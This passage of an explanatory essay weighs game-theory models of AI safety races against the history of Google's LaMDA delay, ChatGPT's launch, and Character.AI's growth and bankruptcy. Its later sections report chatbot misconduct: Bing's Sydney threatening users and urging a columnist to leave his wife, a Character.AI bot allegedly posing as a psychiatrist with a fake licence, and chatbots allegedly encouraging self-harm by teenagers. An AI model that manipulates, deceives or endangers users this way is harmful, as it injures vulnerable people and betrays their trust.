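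The payoffs so far cover only the two firms. Suppose the start-up's early release also causes harm of 40 to other people, such as victims of fraud committed with the chatbot's help. Neither firm counts this harm, so neither changes its decision. A regulator or court could change the start-up's decision by penalizing early release. The start-up gains 65 − 50 = 15 by releasing early, so any penalty above 15 makes it wait.

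Askell and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not compete by abandoning safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of harmful products. Customers can put less market pressure on AI companies because they usually cannot judge how safe a complex model is.

The penalty would also raise the incumbent's payoff from 30 to 50. An established firm may therefore support such a rule out of self-interest, even if the rule is good. The game leaves out what users gain from having a chatbot sooner. If they gain more than other people lose, a penalty that makes everyone wait does more harm than good.

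### Racing to the Precipice

In the release game, a firm either waits or releases. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that can have more than two competitors, each of which chooses how much safety to give up. They are racing to build the first extremely powerful AI, which could transform the world or cause a disaster, so the model applies only loosely to a chatbot launch.

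Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

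The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

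s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

The other two cases give different safety levels. In the table, Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second team, and s cannot exceed 1. The percentages come from the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Disaster risk: 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
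|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | µ/(en) | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | c/(en − e + 1) | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 67% | 83% | 42% |

More enmity makes teams more willing to gamble to stop a rival from winning. More teams usually increase the danger too, because each has less chance of winning safely. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

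More surprisingly, information about capability increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' choose a moderate level of safety. A higher µ reduces the risk in every case, because a team then gains less from cutting precautions.

The formula Δ/e is the most useful for thinking about delay. It implies that a leader can take safety precautions in proportion to its lead, up to complete safety. A firm that postpones training while its rivals continue may therefore be able to take fewer precautions later.

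One reader objected in the online discussion *AI arms race* that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. This is a fair point about chatbots, since the further training that made LaMDA safer also made it better at conversation. Competition for chatbot users also has no fixed end. Askell and colleagues observe that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a firm that loses one round can win the next.

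### Can firms slow down together?

Recent models let competitors react to each other over time. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh criticise the model of Armstrong and colleagues as static, because each team chooses once and cannot respond to its rivals. In their own model, two firms advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. Further progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When this risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

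If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may race until a disaster happens. Information about whether a rival has stopped therefore helps. This is compatible with the result of Armstrong and colleagues, who studied information about how capable each team is.

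Fudenberg and Koh also consider trust, which is a firm's belief that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race. With high trust, two rational firms will rarely race forever. Faster detection can backfire at intermediate trust, because each firm may then wait for the other to stop first.

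*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and resume development. The firms act in their own interest, with no regulator. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. When it is high enough, only keeping pace is stable.

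Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a particular problem for release delays, because rivals may be unable to tell whether a developer is withholding a finished model or has stopped work. A rival that suspects the developer is withholding a model has little reason to slow down.

The model's results are also too optimistic for the chatbot market, because in the model a disaster ends both firms' profits. When a chatbot insults users or helps a fraudster, the harm falls mostly on people outside the firm, as in the release game. Fear of a shared catastrophe may restrain developers of the most dangerous models but do nothing to reduce these smaller harms.

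Competition can be dangerous in other models from 2026, but the models differ on whether it must be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, but firms lack the powers that governments have to enforce such a bargain.

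Some experimental evidence also comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Under the rules set out in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, and the company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. Each unsafe choice also increases the company's own risk.

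In an experiment, players chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind. Differences in the level of risk and in the players' attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. The result resembles Google's hurried launch of Bard, although executives may not behave like participants in an experiment. If companies do behave in the same way, a delay that leaves a careful firm behind may make it less careful later.

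### The unilateralist's curse

In all these models, firms take risks because they expect to profit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful release can be likely even if every firm cares only about the common good, because the most optimistic firm determines whether a release happens. Suppose five firms have similar models, and releasing any of them would do more harm than good. Each firm judges this independently and has a 20% chance of wrongly finding release acceptable. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one releases is 67%. For N firms, each with a chance p of making this error, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

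By the same formula, one cautious firm may achieve little. If one of the five firms promises never to release its model, the risk falls only from 67% to 59%, and that firm gives up its share of the market. If only one firm has such a model, its refusal to release it reduces the risk from 20% to zero until others catch up. A delay therefore protects the public most when the developer has a long lead, which is also when the developer loses least to rivals.

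Real firms do not judge independently. They read the same research and hire from one another, so they are likely to make the same errors. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would fall from 67% to 20%. Commercial pressure raises the chance, since a firm that wants to release will find it easier to believe that release is safe.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a member of such a group should become less willing to act alone. Firms could share their evidence before deciding, or defer to a law or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines. A firm can also correct for the curse alone. Before releasing a model that its equally well-informed rivals have held back, it should ask whether it has made the most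 optimistic error. In one version of the mathematical model, where a typical error has size 1, a firm should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54 when there are two firms, or 1 when there are four.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every group whose members can act alone. This is true in theory, but to avoid the curse a firm must know how many others have considered the same release and rejected it. Companies rarely publish such decisions. OpenAI could have known in 2022 that Google was keeping LaMDA from the public, but it could not easily have known whether the reason was danger, reputation or cost.

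A more basic objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against the principle. The curse is a reason to regret ChatGPT's release only if the release did more harm than good, which the formula cannot show.

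### When competitors can cooperate

Three years before ChatGPT, Askell and colleagues, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, asked what would help AI companies keep to an acceptable standard of safety. They did not want companies to stop competing, only to stop competing by cutting safety. They identified five factors that make such cooperation more likely, and the release game with h = 10 for both firms gives four of them a number:

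- **High trust:** each firm expects the other to keep its word.
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate. In the game, each gets 50 when both wait.
- **Low exposure:** a firm loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not. In the game, it gets only 30.
- **Low advantage:** a firm gains little by cheating on a cooperative rival. In the game, it gets 60 instead of 50.
- **Shared downside:** both lose a lot if neither cooperates. In the game, each gets 40 when both release.

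A smaller first-mover advantage would improve two of these at once. With f = 0.55, a firm that waited alone would get 45. A firm that released alone would also get 45, less than the 50 it would get if it waited too.

These conditions did not hold for Google and OpenAI in 2022. Google's exposure was moderate, since it had other products and could enter the market later. OpenAI had a large advantage from going first, because it had little reputation to lose and could gain a large market. The shared downside was also small, because an embarrassing chatbot would have hurt its own maker far more than the rest of the industry.

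In the release game with f = 0.7 and h = 10, a firm does better by releasing even if it is certain that its rival will wait, so greater trust alone would not make it wait. A penalty above 10 for releasing early would make waiting the better choice for both firms, whether or not they trusted each other, provided that someone could detect an early release and collect the penalty.

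## What Google lost and recovered after ChatGPT

There was no such penalty when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI expected little from the launch, but within two months Google was behind in a market it could have entered first. By late 2026 Google had recovered on most measures, though ChatGPT still had more users.

### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

In 2022, some OpenAI staff were building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface, according to a June 2026 Reuters report republished by Inside Retail. At one point OpenAI considered launching an assistant in March 2023 with its GPT-4 model. But in mid-November 2022 it heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, a message one person recalled as "we got to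 ship this in two weeks".

Reuters relied on four unnamed people and published their account more than three years after the events, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares and their rivalry was news. The account is still plausible, because Anthropic did have a chatbot, the first Claude, which it was holding back for safety research. If the account is right, Claude sped up the race even though Anthropic had not released it, because a rumour about it was enough to make OpenAI hurry. Reuters described no similar reaction to LaMDA, although Google had shown it in public eighteen months earlier. Perhaps OpenAI had seen Google's prerecorded demonstrations and concluded that no launch was near.

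OpenAI's hopes for ChatGPT were modest. Altman's announcement called it "an early demo" and a research release with many limitations (Willison, 2025). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told Forbes that nobody at the company had been "that enamored by it", and OpenAI nearly did not release it. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it in the first five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, had not noticed the launch.

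OpenAI had doubted the demand for a chatbot as much as Google's executives had, but it learned within a week that it was wrong. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports estimates that ChatGPT had 100 million users by January 2023, which may have made it the fastest-growing internet service ever. In September 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

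If OpenAI had kept to a March 2023 release, Google would have had almost four more months. That might not have been enough, since Pichai's nine-month estimate, if counted from ChatGPT's release, ends in the summer of 2023.

### Code red and Bard

Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* recounts that ChatGPT's success led Google to declare a "code red", or internal emergency, and scramble to release its own chatbot. Microsoft had also agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's technology into Office and the Bing search engine. A rival search engine with this technology and Microsoft's money behind it threatened Google more directly than a start-up with a popular chatbot.

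Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. The promotional material included a false answer from Bard, that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken them years before. The error helped erase $100 billion from Alphabet's market value.

The fall in Alphabet's share price is a poor measure of the harm a wrong answer does, since this mistake was about astronomy and injured nobody. Investors were probably reacting to what the mistake suggested about Google's readiness to compete with Microsoft. The fall supports Dean's warning about reputational risk, since ChatGPT kept gaining users despite similar errors.

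Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, as AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* notes. That was less than four months after ChatGPT's release, but by then OpenAI had a stronger model than the one Bard was meant to compete with.

### Users and model rankings

Google later named both its chatbot and the models behind it Gemini. Alphabet said on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports this figure alongside estimates by the research company Comscore of how Americans divide their prompts (the messages they type) among seven chatbots.

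| | ChatGPT | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|
| Latest user count | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | Over 1 billion a month (October 2026) |
| Share of US prompts, January 2026 | 70% | 17% |
| Share of US prompts, June 2026 | 50% | 30% |

ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is larger than the published user counts suggest, because ChatGPT's count is weekly and Gemini's is monthly. Anyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week is also a monthly user, so its monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion and is probably well above that. Gemini's weekly total cannot exceed its monthly total, so ChatGPT leads on either measure.

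The prompt shares are more favourable to Google. In January Americans sent ChatGPT about four prompts for every one they sent Gemini, but by June they sent it fewer than two. These shares reflect both how many people use a chatbot and how heavily they use it. However, they cover only the United States, and Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or the margins of error.

Gemini's growth may also be slowing. The app gained about 200 million monthly users in the first half of 2026 but only about 50 million in the following three months. On 9 October Google limited free users to the lightest Gemini model, which is likely to hurt growth. Alphabet has not disclosed how many people use the app daily, how many pay for it or how much it earns.

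Google has done better with its models. On 28 October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on an index in which the company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. Carbon scored 59, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). But Carbon made up facts more often than Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released two weeks earlier, and it trailed some competitors on other tasks.

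A first-place ranking like this may not last, since Quartz observed that the lead had already changed hands many times by the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release. But Google's recovery doesn't depend on one ranking. Its earlier progress had already led Altman to declare a code red at OpenAI, about three years after Google declared its own.

### Revenue and the share price

Some at Google had feared that chatbots would damage search advertising, and Alphabet's accounts show whether they did. RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 results miss Street view as YouTube ad revenues drop* reported the baseline, the last full quarter before ChatGPT. Infobae gives most of the figures for the same quarter of 2026.

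| Alphabet, July to September | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $69.1 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Advertising revenue | $54.5 billion (all Google advertising) | $74.6 billion (search and YouTube only) |
| Cloud revenue | $6.9 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Net profit | $13.9 billion | $26.2 billion |

The collapse in search revenue that some people predicted did not happen. Search alone brought in $63.4 billion in the 2026 quarter, more than all of Google's advertising, including YouTube, had four years earlier. Inflation accounts for part of the rise, and search might have grown even faster without ChatGPT.

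There are faint signs of a milder problem, which is that AI answers may be attracting more searches while earning less from each. Search revenue grew by 17% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), but by only 12% in the third, less than analysts had expected. Yet the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. In The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Pichai credited this increase to AI features. He has described Google's approach as building the experience first, "followed by monetization", which would fit with lower earnings per search. However, YouTube's advertising growth also slowed in the third quarter, from 13% to 9%, so the cause could equally be a weaker advertising market.

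Cloud computing, in which Google rents out its data centres and sells access to its models, has grown most. Its revenue more than doubled in the year to September 2026 and was about four and a half times its 2022 level. The models that companies use through Google's own interfaces were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, up from 7 billion a year earlier. Much of this business came from demand for AI, which ChatGPT did more than any other product to create, so Google gained something from its rival's launch.

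Google also profits when people choose some of its competitors. Reuters reported that Anthropic passes on part of what its customers pay to partners such as Amazon and Google. Alphabet also owns shares in Anthropic. Those shares and its stake in the rocket company SpaceX drove a $99 billion gain on its investments in the second quarter of 2026. The real market, unlike the fixed one in the release game, grew enough for OpenAI to seek a stock market value of around $1 trillion while Google's revenue nearly doubled.

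Alphabet's shares traded at roughly $100 when ChatGPT came out. On the evening of 28 October 2026 they stood at $295.20, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). They had fallen about 9% within an hour, which removed some $360 billion on paper, more than three times the loss after Bard's error in 2023. Google had just announced a billion Gemini users and the top-ranked model. Infobae attributed the fall mainly to cash flow, because Alphabet had spent $9.1 billion more in the quarter than its business brought in. Investors reacted more sharply to this expensive success than to Bard's error, which anyone who blames the 2023 fall on Google's caution would have to explain.

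### How much of this did the delay cause?

Google lost its chance to be the early leader in chatbots. OpenAI took the lead and has kept it for four years. Google kept its search business and its ability to build leading models. It is harder to tell whether Google would have led if it had released LaMDA sooner.

If Google had released the AI Test Kitchen a year earlier with the same restrictions on conversation, it would probably have gained very little. This is one reason to doubt that the release date put Google at a disadvantage. But the restrictions also came from Google's caution, so if the product's design was to blame, caution was still part of the cause.

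Organisation mattered too. OpenAI's leaders decided in mid-November to ship a chatbot and had it online by the end of the month. Even under a code red, Google needed almost four months to open Bard to the public. At that pace, Google might soon have lost any lead it gained from an early launch, because it would have been slow to act on what it learned from users.

The quality of the model probably mattered too. Bard's poor start and Google's later recovery both fit Pichai's claim that LaMDA was not ready. Alphabet said in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that each user was doing significantly more with the Gemini app, especially since the launch of Gemini 3. It gave no numbers, but if a better model helped win people over in 2025, a worse one probably helped lose them in 2023.

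However, waiting may have caused some of the weakness that Pichai gives as a reason for waiting. A public chatbot in 2021 or early 2022 would have given Google many more conversations to learn from, and if executives had seen a million people start using it in five days, they would have found more staff and computing power for the project.

Anthropic offers a rough comparison. It also had an unreleased chatbot in 2022 and launched it a few months after ChatGPT, and Reuters says it then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. Google took about as long, although it was far larger and had a search business to protect. The obvious explanation for the similarity is the head start that both companies gave OpenAI. But two cases can't settle this, particularly since the companies caught up in different ways, Anthropic with a coding tool for businesses and Google with its models and a consumer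 app.

By delaying, Google most likely lost its best chance to make the chatbot people try first, along with about a year of learning from users. The delay was probably a smaller factor in Bard's weakness, and there is little sign that it did lasting damage to the rest of the company.

Google's profits, chips and existing products kept the setback from growing. In the third quarter of 2026 it invested $51.4 billion, mostly in data centres and chips. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger* (2026) reports that Google began that year planning to invest $175 billion to $185 billion and had raised the range to $195 billion to $205 billion by July. Pichai said that Gemini's next big improvement would require "much larger base models", meaning more pretraining on more hardware.

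Few other companies could have recovered as Google did, by using advertising profits to fund its effort to catch up. A start-up that let a rival go first in 2022 would have had no such profits. Even Google can fund only so much this way, as investors' reaction to its cash flow showed.

### What happened to Google's caution

If falling behind made Google less careful, its delay hurt the public as well as the company. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition that followed ChatGPT "a race to the bottom". She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them. According to the institute's page, ChatGPT's release "probably pushed others to deployment", with Bard as the example.

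Bard's timing supports her, because competition had changed far more in those few months than the chatbot's faults had. Google replied that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was imperfect. That is a fair defence of a trial with outsiders, but it does not explain why Google came to favour such a trial only after a rival had run one.

The Gemini 4 releases show how cautious Google was by late 2026. Google released Argon to paying customers on 13 October. On 28 October it released Carbon, but only to a small group of cybersecurity specialists in its Fairwind Program, and it gave no date for wider access. Thirteen days later, on 10 November, it opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers need a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini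 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so Google staged the release to let defenders repair some flaws before attackers could use the model to look for them. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) says that Google used the interval to gather feedback and strengthen its safeguards, and that early testers found and patched critical vulnerabilities. But the head start was short, so a hospital that takes a month to install a security update would still have been exposed when Carbon went on general sale.

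Waiting thirteen days also did Google very little harm. It was already selling Argon, so customers who wanted a strong Gemini model could buy one, whereas in 2022 it had no other chatbot to keep people from trying ChatGPT. Its staff could also benefit from new models in the meantime. Pichai said teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, though these are the company's own figures.

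Safety may not have been the only reason for the narrow launch. Pichai said capacity was limited when Argon came out, and starting with a small group of users also saves computing power. Google gave no reason for removing the better models from free accounts that month. The cost of answering questions, which Hennessy mentioned in 2023, evidently still affects which models each user can get.

Google has also become cautious about different things. In 2022 its executives worried about trust in search. In November 2026 Google put Carbon into AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine, even though Carbon made up facts more often than the model released four weeks earlier. Google may have good reasons to accept this. Carbon's users have to pay for it and pick it from a menu, and after four years of chatbots most of them know that the answers can be wrong. There are also far fewer of them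 than the hundreds of millions of people LaMDA would have reached through Google Assistant.

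## What early release cost the firms that chose it

De Freitas and Shazeer, who had wanted to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, left Google in late 2021 and founded Character.AI that November. In September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT, they released a public test version of their chatbot service. The service did not use LaMDA and differed from the product they had proposed to Google, but it is the best evidence of what LaMDA's lead researchers did once they no longer needed Google's approval.

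### Character.AI's rise and sale

Character.AI lets people create chatbots that play a character, such as Napoleon or a cartoon hero, and talk to chatbots that others have made. In March 2023 investors put $150 million into the company at a valuation of $1 billion, although it had no revenue (Goldman, *Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders is the latest sign*, 2024). Early critics objected to chatbots that users had modelled on Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein. A Hitler chatbot on a Google website would have embarrassed all of Google. Character.AI tightened its filters, and millions of people signed up.

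Character.AI's head start did not last. Meta introduced its own AI characters in October 2023, and start-ups offered many other companion chatbots. By mid-2024 bigger rivals were encroaching on Character.AI's market, according to Kalley Huang of The Information. Goldman concluded that little prevented competitors from entering the market.

In August 2024 Google rehired both of Character.AI's founders and part of their research team, and licensed the company's technology. The deal valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion. A key motive was to bring back Shazeer, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. He became a co-leader of Gemini and was credited with helping it close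 the gap with ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*. In June 2026 he left Google again to join OpenAI.

Any estimate of what Google's caution cost should include this money. Google paid about a tenth of what it now earns in a quarter, partly to rehire Shazeer, whom it might have kept by allowing a public trial of LaMDA. But it also got the licence and other staff, and Shazeer might have left anyway.

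### The families' lawsuits

Futurism reported that Character.AI marketed its service as safe for children aged 13 and over. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after developing a deep attachment to its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026), Garcia alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safety measures and had not responded adequately when her son expressed thoughts of self-harm.

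Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit. In May 2025 the judge let the case go ahead, including claims against Google.

Other families sued too. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). It limited those users to two hours a day and began removing their access the following month (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). By then the service had been open to the public for three years. The company could have set the same age limit in 2022, but it would have grown more slowly.

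In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are not public, and no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm. State governments continued to sue. Kentucky's attorney general alleged in January that the chatbots had led children into self-harm. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that had allegedly posed as a psychiatrist and given a fake licence number, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

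Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It still had about 12 million active users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mostly because of computing and staff costs, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged legal costs had contributed to its failure but said the business would have been unsustainable without them.

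| Date | Transaction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Investment led by Andreessen Horowitz | $1 billion |
| September 2023 | Reported funding talks, which failed | Over $5 billion |
| August 2024 | Google's licence and hiring deal | $2.5 billion |
| December 2026 | Winning bids in the bankruptcy auction | Over $52 million |

The December figure is not fully comparable with the others because the bidders wanted particular assets, not the company with its debts. It combines a bid of over $32 million for the app and brand with $20 million from Disney for a technology licence, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users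 under 18. The sales still needed a judge's approval. On 3 December, state attorneys general who opposed them asked for a week's delay, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026).

Young users and their families suffered the worst of the alleged harm, while the people who built the company did much better. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Shazeer had made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Google deal. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years. That is more than three times the value of the winning bids. People with unsettled claims must seek payment from a bankrupt company that listed its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each. However, the judge declined for now to approve legal releases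 that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

### Did Google prevent harm or move it?

Google's refusal did not keep open-ended chatbots from the public for long. De Freitas and Shazeer launched a service just ten months after founding a company, and OpenAI followed soon after.

Google's refusal to release LaMDA probably reduced the number of people exposed in the meantime, since Google Assistant had about forty times as many users as Character.AI.

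However, the people Character.AI did reach may have faced a greater risk. A voice assistant that sets timers and answers questions does not encourage the kind of attachment Garcia described, whereas Character.AI's users came for relationships with characters. Google also had safety reviewers who could stop a launch, as Character.AI's founders knew from experience. So Google's caution seems to have moved the risk to a smaller group of users, at a firm that protected them less. This is likely but not certain, because nobody knows how Google would have changed its product to win users once it was competing for them.

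Withholding LaMDA did not keep Google from being sued over a chatbot. Families sued Google because of its ties to Character.AI's founders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Google had replied that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing its model. But under a 2024 deal, Google had rehired both founders and paid for the technology before Garcia sued, which made it harder for Google to distance itself from Character.AI.

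### Tay, Galactica and Bing

Large companies also released chatbots early, and their failures were quicker and less damaging to them. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon found it would repeat whatever they told it to, and Microsoft withdrew it within about 16 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, apologised and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

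Tay embarrassed Microsoft and harmed the people it insulted. Microsoft had no popular American chatbot whose sales could suffer, and by December it had released Zo, a more restricted successor. Tay may have affected Google's position more than Microsoft's, since some Google employees still had it in mind when Google refused to release Meena.

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science trained on millions of papers. Visitors to its website could ask for a summary of the research on a subject or an encyclopaedia article. They quickly got fluent nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down after three days, though researchers could still download the model.

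In such a short time Galactica probably misled few people, and Meta had no scientific search business to lose. Meta's main loss may have been a missed opportunity, because thirteen days after it withdrew the demonstration, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people loved even though it also made up facts and references. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as an experiment in conversation, while Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, who have good reason not to tolerate invented references. Meta was more careful with its next language model, Llama. In February 2023 it offered Llama only to researchers who applied, but someone leaked the model within about a week.

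The Bing chatbot, which Microsoft built on OpenAI's technology, opened to a limited group on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's launch demonstration also contained errors, including misstated figures from a clothing company's accounts, but its shares did not fall the way Alphabet's did. Users then found that in long conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney and sometimes threatened people. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, but began to relax the limit within days.

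Users who talked to Sydney were mostly disturbed or amused, and Microsoft got a lot of attention. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". But Bing hardly gained on Google. Bloomberg reported, citing the web analytics company StatCounter, that Bing had 3.4% of the worldwide search market at the end of 2023, up less than one percentage point from before the launch. Even a small gain was welcome, because Microsoft had estimated that each point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue.

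Microsoft's result is evidence that early release alone doesn't win a market. Bing had a stronger model than Bard at first, a famous launch and a well-known owner, but most people kept using their usual search engine. ChatGPT succeeded with a new kind of product, for which people had no such habits.

### ChatGPT in court

OpenAI gained the most from releasing early and now faces the most lawsuits. Matt and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most harmful thoughts and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

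The Raines also allege that OpenAI moved up the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to get ahead of a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into about a week. If they can prove this, it would be direct evidence that fear of a rival shortened safety work. But OpenAI released GPT-4o eighteen months after ChatGPT, when the company was already the market leader, so the harm in these cases can't simply be attributed to the original decision to release in 2022.

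More families sued in November 2025 and through 2026, and some of the plaintiffs had never used the chatbot. The family of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University sued over the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, and another suit concerns a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. The San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet, reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco by 1 December 2026. It is still unclear whether the law can hold the company responsible, as KQED noted in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

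On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general also announced suits against OpenAI, which were separate but coordinated and shared large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Suits under consumer law may be more dangerous to OpenAI than the families' cases, because a state can often win by showing that a company misled its customers, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

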